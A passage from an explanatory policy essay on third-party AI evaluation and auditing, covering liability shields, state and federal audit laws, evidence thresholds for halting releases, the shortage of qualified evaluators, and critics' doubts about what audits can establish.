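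Protecting evaluators from lawsuits can excuse carelessness. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would make licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. If an evaluator passed a model after a negligent test, someone harmed by that model could not sue the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid this kind of gap in liability, and making protection conditional on good practice is a sensible way to do so.

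Some laws protect the company that hires the evaluator. In 2026, Connecticut started a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if somebody sues it. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also creates the legal shield that Apollo Research warned about in 2023. A court should at least ask whether the evaluator had examined the danger that caused the harm.

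### Power to act on the findings

The fall in pollution in Gujarat depended on a regulator that punished factories, which is the part that Alfour says AI evaluation lacks.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that a senior employee answer for the company's response and that serious problems go to the board. Board members can dismiss a chief executive, so reporting to them has some force, but they also have a duty to the company. The recommendations also include telling a government body about the worst problems if the company fails to deal with them. Kalkar and colleagues would leave the consequences to regulators and courts and treat an evaluator's findings as "evidence, not verdicts". This keeps evaluators from making political decisions about how much risk the public should bear.

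Illinois has gone further than California and New York. Under a law it passed in July 2026, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer, and will check whether the developer has complied with the law. California passed a law in September that lets the state approve independent evaluators, but developers don't have to use them. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department.

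A law that lets officials stop a release would have to specify how much evidence they need. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This would prevent officials from blocking a product over a trivial fault. But evaluators can rarely show that a catastrophe is imminent. Their results are usually worrying but inconclusive, which would leave the company free to continue.

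A much lower bar would stop many safe models. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 60% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. If officials held back every flagged model, they would stop 60 dangerous models and 90 safe ones, so three of every five models held back would be safe. A second, independent test of the same quality would clear 81 of those 90 safe models, but also 24 of the 60 dangerous ones. Better tests would reduce both kinds of mistake. Until they exist, legislators have to decide which mistake is worse, and the answer could reasonably differ between a customer service tool and a model that can attack computer networks.

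### How few evaluators qualify

These rules assume there are enough people to carry them out. Adan and colleagues examined twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and three joint tests by the international network. They asked who had designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, money and model access it depended on. Eight of the evaluations had an African evaluator and could be measured against AEF-1, but none of these documented all the minimum conditions. The two that came closest, in Uganda and South Africa, were short of funding but did not depend on a developer's goodwill.

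Adan and colleagues point out that few academic evaluations anywhere would meet the standard. They worked from published documents, so an evaluator may have met a condition without recording it, and they didn't study METR, Apollo Research or similar organisations. Their results therefore can't establish how many evaluators qualify worldwide, but they suggest that official status is not enough. Kenya's government institute designed new tasks on fraud and phishing for the network's test of AI agents, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada, a much richer country, ran a model themselves in any of the three exercises.

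There are also too few institutions to check the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues note that no criteria or bodies yet exist for certifying individual AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. Until one exists, a law that suddenly required hundreds of audits would probably produce many poor ones. Legislators could start by requiring audits of only the few largest developers and extend the requirement as the field grows. Illinois has done roughly this by limiting its law to large developers and delaying the audits until 2028.

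### Can any audit be enough?

Critics such as Alfour make the more basic objection that auditors compare a company with a standard, and nobody knows what standard would show that a highly capable model is safe. If the standard is inadequate, even fully independent auditors with unlimited access could only certify that the company had met it. Because the auditors would deserve their good reputation, the public might then trust the company more than before.

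Brundage and colleagues propose auditing but think its two highest levels of assurance are beyond present methods. Even the highest, AAL-4, would only rule out serious deception by the company, and an honest company can still be wrong about its own model. METR found Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and better rules on payment or publication would not have supplied the missing science.

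Audits could still help someone who wants development to stop. Under a law like the one Barnett and Thiergart propose, an auditor who reported "insufficient evidence" would give the regulator grounds to refuse permission. The critics' objection is therefore strongest against audits that let a company proceed when the evidence is inconclusive.

A ban or a pause would also need inspectors, because governments would have to find out whether a company was secretly training a larger model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could check whether companies were keeping promises to slow down. An inspector can count chips and examine training records without judging whether a model is safe. These checks are much closer to measuring factory smoke than capability tests are, so the Gujarat rules would probably work better for them.
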